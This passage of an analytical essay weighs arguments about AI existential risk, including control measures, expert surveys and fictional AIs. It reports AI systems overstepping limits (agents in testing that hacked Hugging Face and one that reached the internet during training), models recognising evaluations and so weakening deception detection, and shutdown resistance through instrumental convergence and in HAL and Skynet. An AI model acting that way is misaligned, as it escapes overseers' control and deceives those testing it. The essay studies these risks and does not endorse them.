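Doubling the pace of AI progress is still a large effect, and it didn't depend on other industries adopting AI. The AI Futures Project is right that call-centre employment and national productivity are very little help in predicting when superintelligence could arrive. The human work that Narayanan describes could slow an AI company down, but slow adoption elsewhere couldn't.

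Narayanan and Kapoor have partly adjusted their position. In 2025 they wrote that the speed of progress in AI methods was "not directly relevant" to its effects on society. Later that year, in a footnote to their guide, they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern, though he was not very worried about it.

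By September, Narayanan was calling fully automated self-improvement a more important target for regulation than superintelligence, because it could remove the human work that keeps people in control. He still doubts self-improvement would produce superintelligence. But someone who wants to regulate what happens inside an AI company can't also treat the speed of development there as irrelevant.

### Capability and power

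Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't expect even an extremely capable AI system to take over, because they distinguish capability from power. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, so a brilliant adviser with no money, staff or passwords has very little power.

In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, AI would escape human control in two steps. It would gain power by becoming more capable, then use that power against people's interests. Alignment researchers mostly focus on the second step and try to make powerful systems well-intentioned. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on the first and keep capable systems from gaining much power.

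An AI that managed a hospital's medicines, for example, could have permission to order from approved suppliers within a fixed budget. An unusually large order would stop the system automatically, and auditors would check its records. If the AI had the wrong goal, it could waste some money, but it couldn't spend the hospital's savings on computing power. Engineers already use all these methods in ordinary software.

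Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to insist on such limits, because unreliable AI is bad for business. Among makers of self-driving cars, Waymo had a reputation for caution and did well. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the market worked less well for social media, where it is much harder to trace a harm to a particular product.

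Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a dangerous system would be trusted with important decisions. They argue that a robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would fail its first trials, long before it was given that much responsibility. This is a good answer to the worry about systems that take orders too literally, but a poor one to the worry about systems that behave well until they have power. They call deception "a mere engineering problem" and point out that AI can help detect it. But some models can recognise when they are being tested, which has already made one of the main detection methods less reliable.

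The AI Futures Project accepts that controls like these are valuable while AI is near human level, but doubts they would hold against a superintelligent opponent. It compares them to ordinary computer security, which stops most criminals but not a determined intelligence service. Organisations that face hostile intelligence services also check their staff's loyalty, which is roughly what alignment does for AI.

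The incidents of 2026 also challenge the guide's claim that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were still being tested, the one that reached the internet in September was still in training, and nobody had decided to trust either with anything important. OpenAI's new safeguards are the kinds of control that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, so the incidents support their methods but show that developers need them much earlier.

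### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, over nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands. For example, restricting a model's ability to write persuasive emails would obstruct salespeople as well as thieves, because the model can't distinguish between them. Spam filters, safer browsers and staff training can stop email fraud wherever the message came from.

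The journalist Derek Thompson finds the argument that AI is a normal technology persuasive about jobs but not about danger. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) argues that AI is abnormal because new and dangerous abilities can surprise even its developers, so governments may have to stop companies from selling some products.

Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (2026). They agreed that slow adoption offers no protection from misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company first. Their case for safety relies instead on defenders gaining at least as much from AI as attackers do. Automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems. Even so, in the early years of the internet, teenagers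 could knock major websites offline. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI, and think governments have invested far too little in protecting them.

People who see AI as a normal technology think restricting access to the best models would delay misuse by only a few months, since freely downloadable models are about that far behind. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which governments can track, but AI needs nothing that is as easy to track. Toner adds in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that any fixed level of ability soon becomes cheaper to achieve, so if one model can help a novice make a dangerous virus today, many soon will.

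This is a strong argument about misuse, but it applies less well to superintelligence. The first superintelligent system would probably need the most advanced chips and the largest data centres, which only a few organisations have. A delay of months could also matter a good deal if AI were doubling the pace of its own development.

Two further difficulties follow from Kapoor and Narayanan's own reasoning. A misaligned AI, like an attacker, wouldn't need anyone to adopt it. Resilience, like trial and error, works only when people can recover from a failure.

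They acknowledge that the two policies conflict. Many measures would help either way, such as incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and early-warning systems. But releasing models openly, which they favour to prevent a few companies from holding all the power, could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. They recommend releasing models cautiously and being ready to change course, although nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

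### Whether talk of extinction serves the industry

Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, surveillance and job losses deserve much more attention than a machine takeover. Other critics say that warnings of extinction are themselves part of the problem.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), published in the British magazine Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate. He says companies present their founders as geniuses whose creations nobody else can understand, so a warning about the technology also advertises it. Ball thinks journalists assume that the people who build AI must know best, and he quotes the linguist Emily Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". He would rather challenge that assumption than argue over whether the risk is 1%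 or 10%.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) also objects to technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, doubts that these leaders could build superintelligence at all. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) calls recursive self-improvement a "rhetorical crutch" that lets their companies avoid explaining how they would build it.

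Newport's charge was more convincing before anyone had measured AI's effect on research. Companies can now cite METR's estimate as well as a story, though the estimate doesn't show that superintelligence is near. Ball is right that building a technology doesn't make someone an expert on its effects on society. An engineer may understand a model's training well but know little about how governments or markets would react.

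But a financial motive doesn't make a claim false. If a company would warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real, its warning is not evidence either way. Companies also have a motive to play the danger down, since frightening products attract regulation. Williams (2026) argues in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that many well-informed people take superintelligence seriously, including pioneers of AI and people with impressive forecasting records, so it would be wrong to dismiss them all as charlatans.

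Several prominent people who warn of extinction have also left the companies. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Jacob Coxon, whose public resignation from Anthropic set off much of the alarm in September 2026, had also worked at OpenAI. He is quitting the industry, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. People who give up their jobs to issue a warning are probably sincere. Ball could reply that sincere people can be wrong, and he suspects that the industry has come to believe its own myth. He may be right, but that is a different accusation from saying that the warnings are marketing.

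#### Present harms and limited attention

Some critics argue that fears about superintelligence distract from other problems, whatever the motives of the people who raise them. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, writes that safety fears "completely hijacked" discussion of AI in September, as they seem to do at least once a year. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues made the fullest version of this argument in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, published in 2023 soon after the Statement on AI Risk. They argued that governments pass only so many laws a year and researchers have limited time, so making extinction risk a global priority would take attention from surveillance, disinformation and the effect of AI on workers. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, so people within the industry disagree about this.

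Richards and colleagues consider extinction by a rogue AI possible but very unlikely. AI relies on people to mine metals, make chips and run power stations, so a superintelligent system would have good reason to keep them alive. It could do without them only in a fully automated economy, and people would see that coming and could intervene along the way. This is reassuring about the next few years but less so about the longer term, because each step towards automation would make money for someone.

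They also compare the extinction argument to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite punishment makes even a tiny chance of hell outweigh everything else. The comparison works against anyone who thinks the size of the stakes settles the matter, but not against estimates as large as Carlsmith's 5% or Irving's 50%.

Richards and colleagues don't want research on extinction risk to stop, and they agree that some of it helps with present problems. Methods for detecting manipulation by AI could protect people from fraud now and from a more dangerous system later. Keeping AI out of nuclear command makes sense whether the AI is highly capable or just faulty. Closer monitoring of AI agents would have helped Hugging Face in 2026.

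The overlap is limited. Rules against publishing powerful models might help contain a superintelligent system, but they could also protect large companies from competition and make models harder for outsiders to study. Alignment research does not help call-centre workers who lose their jobs. Revelio Labs found that, in the middle-income countries it studied, half of those who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

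## What surveys of experts show

People who fear extinction from AI and people who dismiss the risk can both cite surveys to claim that experts agree with them. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, polled leading AI researchers and wrote in MIT Technology Review that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. Two critics replied that his poll had not asked about threats.

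### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* used surveys of AI researchers as evidence of when human-level AI would arrive. Arguing against the book, Etzioni wrote to 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and asked when they thought people would achieve superintelligence. Eighty (41%) replied. None expected it within a decade, 7.5% expected it within 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose "in more than 25 years", and 25% thought it would never happen. Etzioni combined the last two groups and reported that 92.5% of the fellows put superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. The answers appear in *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a page by the research group AI Impacts.

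Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe answered Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that he had asked about timing, not danger. Astronomers asked when an asteroid would reach the Earth could all answer "in more than 25 years", whether they expected a collision or a near miss. They also complained that Etzioni had ignored what made the book influential, which was its explanation of how superintelligent AI could do harm.

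Even on timing, Etzioni's poll didn't contradict Bostrom. According to FHI, the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, Dafoe and Russell found its results similar to those of an earlier survey by Bostrom and a colleague. In that survey, from 2012 and 2013, the median expert gave even odds of human-level AI arriving by some time between 2040 and 2050. Anyone who still believed this in 2016 would naturally choose "more than 25 years" for superintelligence, which is harder to build. Respondents to the earlier survey also put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three.

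Etzioni apologised, and the magazine printed his response below the article.

### Surveys that asked about danger

Several later surveys have asked about danger directly, and the two largest produced very different headline results. In a survey that AI Impacts ran in October 2023, more than a third of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). When a team at University College London surveyed AI researchers in mid-2024, only about 3% named existential risk as their main worry (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*).

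Three smaller surveys cover other groups. The researcher who led the 25 interviews about automating AI research had earlier surveyed 111 AI professionals on how well they knew the basic ideas of AI safety. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting of AI safety leaders polled the attendees. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked its expert panel how likely an AI catastrophe would be at different speeds of progress.

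| Survey | Date | Sample | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 authors at six leading AI venues | 15% | Probability of extinction or something as bad | 38–51% gave at least 10%, depending on the wording |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 AI researchers, 3,718 of whom answered this question | 7.6% | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
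| Familiarity survey | Published in 2025 | 111 AI professionals | 10% | Knowledge of safety concepts and views on catastrophic risk | 21% had heard of instrumental convergence; 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |
| Safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 people who agreed to share their answers | Invited event | Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
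| Forecasting Research Institute, Wave 9 | 2026 | Expert panel | Standing panel | Probability that an AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

The first three surveys predate the incidents of 2026 and the recent speed-up in AI research. The most cited figures on extinction are more than three years old.

### How one researcher could give both answers

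Clara, a hypothetical researcher, thinks it almost certain that criminals will use AI to defraud millions of people over the next few years. She also thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction. She would answer "10%" if AI Impacts asked her for the probability of extinction, and "misuse" if the London team asked what one thing worries her most. Both answers are honest, and they don't conflict. If every AI researcher were like Clara, 100% of respondents to the first survey would give extinction at least a 10% chance, and nobody in the second would name it as their main worry.

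Clara might even have the same event in mind both times. AI Impacts asked about "future AI advances" causing extinction, which includes terrorists using AI to design a virus. The London team would probably have counted that scenario as malicious use.

The AI Impacts survey suggests that many real researchers resemble her. About half the respondents rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, and 86% said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh by the share who chose extreme concern. The two surveys therefore agree fairly well about what researchers worry about most, although people usually cite them for opposing views.

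Clara's priorities are still odd, because a 10% chance of killing eight billion people means 800 million deaths on average, far more harm than fraud could do. If she took the 10% literally, extinction would probably be her biggest worry. She may, like most people, worry more about things that are close, likely and within her power to change, or she may not be very confident in the 10%. The London result is some evidence that researchers' extinction estimates don't worry them much, but it can't show that the estimates are low, because the team didn't ask for any.

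#### What counts as existential risk

The 3.4% also depends on how the London team sorted the answers. They read 3,718 replies and assigned each up to three of 51 codes. "Existential risk" was one. Several neighbouring codes had their own totals:

| Code | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

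For example, the team filed a reply that AGI was approaching and "we are not ready" under "safety". Adding all five codes gives 12%, several times the headline figure, though the true share is lower if some answers had more than one of these codes. But grouping the other worries just as broadly raises their share too. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so worries about what people do with AI would still be about twice as common.

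O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI as a normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. Their data support this as a description of what researchers think about day to day. Responsible AI UK's article about the survey, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because a person who names only one concern may have others.

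The London team avoided probabilities because they think AI Impacts treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking everyone for a number hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that every policy on AI already relies on guesses about the future. She would rather use the guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. She also says the survey disproved the earlier claim that nobody working in AI worried about extinction, a finding that doesn't depend on the forecasts being accurate.

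Probability questions can also reveal some of the variety that the London team wanted to see. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Respondents also disagreed about which pace of progress would make them most hopeful for humanity. About 35% chose slower progress, 38% chose faster, and 27% chose the pace at the time.

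### How wording changes the answer

AI Impacts asked about extinction in four ways. Each person answered the last question below and one of the other three, chosen at random. The first three concern "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The figures come from Grace and colleagues and from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

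| Question | Respondents | Gave at least 10% | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI advances cause it? | 1,321 | 47% | 5% | 16.2% |
| Will human inability to control AI cause it? | 661 | 51% | 10% | 19.4% |
| Will AI advances cause it within 100 years? | 655 | 41% | 5% | 14.4% |
| Will the long-run impact of human-level AI be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)"? | 2,704 | 38% | 5% | 9% |

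The first two results are inconsistent. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances of every kind, because the second includes the first. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves. With groups this size, the gap of four percentage points could be due to chance. Naming a cause may also make a disaster easier to imagine, and so make it seem more likely.

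The fourth version has the lowest mean, perhaps because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Someone who would answer 20% when asked only about extinction may give a smaller number when they also have to assign probabilities to four other outcomes.

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complains that many of the questions take the perspective of people who already fear extinction, and that some tell respondents to assume that human-level AI will be built. He is right that not every researcher accepts that assumption. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that human-level AI will ever be built, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it is, puts the overall risk from it at 4%. However, only the fourth version contains that assumption, and the other three produced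 higher figures.

In all four versions, respondents could have been thinking of something other than extinction, which Grace calls one of the survey's weaknesses. She included permanent disempowerment to cover any outcome that would effectively be the end for humanity, but some respondents commented that they had other disasters in mind. Newspapers that report the result as "a 5% chance of extinction" are wrong, because the survey did not measure the chance of extinction alone.

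#### Bigger effects elsewhere

Wording made much more difference to the same researchers' forecasts of timing. AI Impacts asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others the same question about every occupation, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close together because an occupation is made up of tasks.

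Answers also depended on whether respondents were given a probability and asked for a year, or given a year and asked for a probability. On the question about tasks, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, compared with 34 years for the second group.

The most extreme example of how the way a question is asked can change the answers comes from college graduates rather than AI researchers. A team gave some of them examples of unlikely events, such as the one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked for the chance of extinction from AI in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those from people who answered the ordinary question.

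If AI researchers behaved the same way, the 5% would mean very little. Grace doubts that they would. She makes a good argument that someone who meant one in a million but felt obliged to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers, but this is weaker evidence because people who find the risk alarming are more likely to think about it a lot.

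Researchers can also misinterpret survey answers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, and the institute at first presented this as the probability of rapid progress. But an expert could be sure that progress will be slow and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The institute changed its report after a reader pointed this out.

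### Medians, means and thresholds

The answers to AI Impacts' first extinction question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a journalist could accurately report either figure. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the mean is their total divided by the number of people. Five people who answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65% would have the same median and mean as the survey. If the highest answer were 95% instead, the mean would rise to 22.2% and the median would stay at 5%.

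The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks. The mean suits a reader who doesn't know which researcher is right and wants to weight them all equally. But it gives a lot of influence to careless answers, including those of people who type 50% when they mean they don't know.

Medians can exaggerate small changes in opinion here because people tend to answer in round numbers. When the question mentioned losing control, the share of people answering 10% or more rose only from 47% to 51%, but the median doubled from 5% to 10%. It moved that far because the share passed half and few people answer 7% or 8%.

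### Who answers

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted didn't take part. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the results exaggerate how worried the field is. The size of the effect is easy to calculate. If a share s of respondents is worried, and worried people are k times as likely to respond as everyone else, the worried share of the whole field is:

s / (s + k × (1 − s))

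| How much likelier worried people are to respond | If 38% of respondents are worried | If 51% are |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 38% | 51% |
| Twice as likely | 23% | 34% |
| Three times as likely | 17% | 26% |

Even if there were a very strong bias in who responded, about one in six AI researchers would still give at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. A much weaker bias could change the median. On the fourth version of the question, 57.8% of respondents answered 5% or more. If researchers with that view were 1.4 times as likely to respond as the others, the median for the whole field would be below 5%.

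Grace's evidence that this didn't happen is fairly strong. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts offered $50 to most of the people it invited, to give them a reason to answer even if they didn't care about the subject. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few sceptics can have quit over the questions about extinction. The median was also 5% among respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so campaigners can't have produced that result.

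Some bias surely remains. Women were about two-thirds as likely to respond as the average person invited, and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond, but gave higher estimates of the risk. Authors with more than 1,000 citations also responded less often, though their views on extremely bad outcomes were close to everyone else's. Respondents with at least 20 years in their field were a little less worried, and 48% of them answered 5% or more.

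The London survey is more prone to this problem. The team invited 99,516 authors without offering payment. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who began the survey, but the 4,260 people in the final analysis were about 4% of those invited. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in such questions are unlikely to represent the whole field. This could skew the results in either direction, since a survey about responsibility and regulation might attract people who already care more about bias and privacy than about rogue machines.

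### Which experts to ask

The median safety leader in the February 2026 poll gave a 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, while the median AI researcher in 2023 gave 5% for the next hundred years. Few people would devote a career to preventing a disaster they thought almost impossible, so safety leaders are bound to give high estimates. They have also spent more time on the question than most AI researchers, which could make them better judges of it.

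In the 2025 survey of AI professionals, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, although it is central to the argument that superintelligent AI would resist shutdown. The respondents who knew the fewest safety concepts were also the least concerned. Learning about safety may make people more concerned, or concerned people may be more likely to learn about it, and one survey of 111 people can't show which. A researcher who gives a low estimate of the risk may have considered the argument and rejected it, or may never have encountered it.

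In the AI Impacts survey, 55% of researchers attributed concern about future risks from AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. That is hard to reconcile with their own answers on extinction, unless they think the public fears the wrong things.

Other surveys look beyond AI research. Researchers at the University of Queensland and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk using the Delphi method, in which experts see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. According to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), the specialists consider AI a severe threat to national security, finance and the information technology sector. MIT Sloan reports that they put the risk of catastrophe far above what safety standards normally allow. That risk includes people using AI to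 hack systems or build biological weapons, so it isn't limited to superintelligence.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) surveyed people who work in national security about what they believe AI can do. Their beliefs matter even if they are wrong, because officials may rely on AI too much if they overrate it or fail to prepare if they underrate it. But a survey of this kind measures how governments are likely to act, and adds little evidence about how dangerous superintelligent AI would be.

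### What happened when experts and forecasters argued

If the disagreement came from ignorance of the other side's reasons, a long discussion ought to shrink it. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in a tournament in 2022. Superforecasters and experts predicted a range of threats to humanity on their own, then explained their reasoning to each other in teams and could change their answers. After months of this, Grace and colleagues report, the median estimates that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 were still far apart:

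| Group | Median |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risks | 2% |
| AI experts | 3% |
| General experts on existential risk | 4.75% |

There were few AI experts, and the margin of error on their median runs from about 0.5% to 10%. Even the low end is above the superforecasters' figure.

This may be because the participants had too many subjects to cover, so in 2023 the institute brought together 22 people to discuss AI alone for eight weeks. Eleven were AI experts worried about the technology, and eleven were sceptics, mostly superforecasters. Neither side moved far towards the other. By the end, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%.

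The participants also looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap by only about one point on average. Most of the disagreement must therefore rest on questions that a few years of evidence won't settle, such as how much weight to give a theoretical argument about an event that has never happened.

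The two sides were much closer on the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Severe harm could mean extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. Part of the disagreement is therefore about speed, because the sceptics expected slower change, with more time to adapt.

#### Asking "what if?"

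Conditional questions can separate disagreements about speed from disagreements about danger. In a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027.

The institute's later panel did something similar for catastrophe. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress was slow, and 10% if it was rapid. Ignoring the possibilities in between, an expert who accepts both figures and gives rapid progress a 25% chance should put the overall risk at 4%:

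0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

If that expert raises the chance of rapid progress to 75% because of evidence from 2026, their estimate of the overall risk doubles to 8%, even though their view of how dangerous AI is hasn't changed.

### How good the forecasts have been

Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, so the closest substitute is accuracy on questions about AI that have since been settled. Both experts and superforecasters have done poorly on these. AI systems won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given an average chance of 2.3% that this would happen by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%.

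Respondents to AI Impacts' survey made a similar mistake a year later. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, but AI systems solved major open problems in 2026.

These errors are about how fast AI would improve, and they don't necessarily mean that the people who made them also underestimated the danger. When the institute checked the tournament's near-term questions, accuracy on them had no clear relationship with views on extinction. How quickly an AI will learn mathematics is weak evidence of whether it will turn against people.

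Experts' estimates of the danger also did not rise when they began to expect advanced AI sooner. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the predicted date for machines that could do every task moved 13 years closer, which should make a bad outcome more likely because it leaves less time to prepare. Yet the average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the median stayed at 5%, as it had been in 2016. Some respondents may have had good reasons for becoming more hopeful, perhaps because governments and companies had begun to take the subject seriously. It is also possible that many people choose 5% because it seems a reasonable number for something unlikely but serious.

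Waiting for the outcome won't help much either. Suppose someone is undecided between the 0.12% of the sceptics and the 20% of the worried group, and gives each an even chance of being right. If 2100 arrives without a catastrophe, the sceptics will have predicted this with 99.88% confidence and the worried group with 80%. The chance that the sceptics were right then rises from 50% to:

0.9988 / (0.9988 + 0.80) ≈ 56%

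## How fiction and public images shape beliefs about AI risk

Most people first came across the idea of superintelligent AI in films and novels rather than from experts, and sceptics often dismiss the danger as science fiction. It is hard to show how much of the public's fear comes from stories, but the fear could be justified even if all of it did.

### Four stories about machines that turn on people

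The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.*, a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek that opened in Prague in 1921. In the play, a factory makes artificial people from living material and sells them as cheap workers. One of the factory's scientists makes some of the robots more like humans. The robots come to resent serving people who do no work, and they kill everyone except a builder who works with his hands as they do. They become dangerous by becoming more human, and their motives are those of an oppressed class.

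Isaac Asimov had grown tired of stories about robot rebellions, so he gave his fictional robots three laws, which he first set out in full in the story "Runaround" (1942). A robot may not harm a person or, by doing nothing, let a person come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the first two laws.

In many of Asimov's stories, obedient robots do the wrong thing. In "Runaround", an engineer casually orders an expensive robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool on Mercury. The robot's makers gave it an unusually strong version of the third law, which requires it to protect itself, so it circles the pool at the distance where the danger balances the order. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), machines that manage the world economy quietly take charge of humanity to protect it.

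HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), controls a spaceship and has no body of its own. After HAL reports a fault that nobody can find, two astronauts secretly discuss disconnecting it. HAL reads their lips, kills one of them and three hibernating crew members, and tells the survivor that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. I. J. Good, who wrote about the intelligence explosion in 1965, advised Kubrick on the film.

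In *The Terminator* (1984), the American military puts a computer network called Skynet in charge of its weapons. Skynet decides that all people are a threat, starts a nuclear war, and later sends a humanoid machine back in time to kill the mother of the resistance leader. The 1991 sequel adds that Skynet attacked because its operators tried to shut it down. Most people probably remember the metal skeleton with red eyes better than the attempted shutdown that led to the war.

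### What the technical argument shares with the stories

Among fictional AIs, HAL comes closest to the technical argument for AI risk. The astronauts' plan to disconnect HAL would stop it from completing its mission, and it is able to prevent them. Russell's coffee-fetching robot has the same reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not then fetch the coffee.

The argument that AI could be dangerous doesn't assume that it would resent people, as Čapek's robots do. It doesn't assume consciousness either, although HAL tells the astronaut disconnecting it that it is afraid, and the *Terminator* films describe Skynet as self-aware. A dangerous AI also wouldn't need a humanoid body, since a system with internet access could break into computers or pay people to act for it.

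Asimov was right that a machine can follow its instructions and still do something its makers never wanted. But the engineers in his stories can install a law in a robot's brain and rely on the robot to apply it. Developers can't do this with today's neural networks, whose aims they shape only indirectly through training. Asimov also thought robots needed a separate law to make them protect themselves. Under instrumental convergence, self-protection would follow from the duty to obey orders, because a destroyed robot can't carry them out.

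Hollywood also has friendlier machines. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* describes one of Hollywood's main plots as the Pinocchio story, in which a machine like Commander Data in *Star Trek* wants to be human, as the puppet wanted to be a real boy. The technical argument gives no reason to expect an AI to want to be human, and an AI that did could still have other goals that conflicted with people's.

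### Four hopes and four fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study how people imagine AI, proposed in 2019 that stories about intelligent machines in the English-speaking West express four main hopes, each paired with a fear.

| Hope | Paired fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI helps people live much longer | Inhumanity: people lose what makes them human |
| Ease: machines do the work | Obsolescence: nobody needs people any more |
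| Gratification: machines provide pleasure and company | Alienation: people prefer machines to each other |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising: AI turns that power against them |

In Cave and Dihal's account, a hope tends to become its paired fear when people lose control of the machines. Skynet fits the last row because it begins as a weapon meant to make America safer. *R.U.R.* fits two rows because people stop having children when robots do everything, and then the robots rebel.

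Only one of these fears is about machines seizing power, so people can fear AI without fearing a takeover. When Cave, Dihal and a colleague used the eight themes in a British survey, only an easier life and a longer life produced more excitement than concern. According to *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), about half of the respondents could give a plausible definition of AI, and 25% associated it mainly with robots.

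#### Glowing brains and white robots

Press pictures may encourage people to associate AI with human-like machines. Articles about AI are often illustrated with a white humanoid robot, a glowing blue brain, or a robot's hand reaching for a human one. Better Images of AI, a non-profit project that supplies free alternatives, objects that such pictures make software look like a person and hide the people and machinery behind it. A study of science fiction, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, found that a human-like body helped make a machine seem intelligent.

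Newspapers changed their words as well as their pictures after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that words and phrases connected with danger, such as "risk" and "harm", became more common in sentences about AI. Journalists also referred more often to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without explaining what they were. A reader who sees "AI dangers" beside a picture of a robot may assume these are the dangers shown in films, but analysing newspapers can't show whether readers do this.

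### Do stories and pictures change minds?

The evidence that science fiction makes people fear AI is thin. The best experiment tested images from films, not the films themselves. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a definition of AI. The team randomly assigned each person to also read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, that it could end humanity, both claims, or neither. It also randomly assigned them to see pictures of the Terminator and two other film villains, friendly real robots, or the virtual assistants Alexa and Siri, or to see no picture.

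Participants then said how far they supported developing, funding and banning AI, which gave each a score from 0 (most opposed) to 4 (most supportive). The film pictures had no clear effect on their own. People who read the hopeful sentence scored 2.59 on average, and people who read the frightening one scored 2.41, a difference of 0.17 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person from the hopeful group would be more supportive than one from the frightening group about 55% of the time, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. Neither group differed significantly from people who had read no extra sentence.

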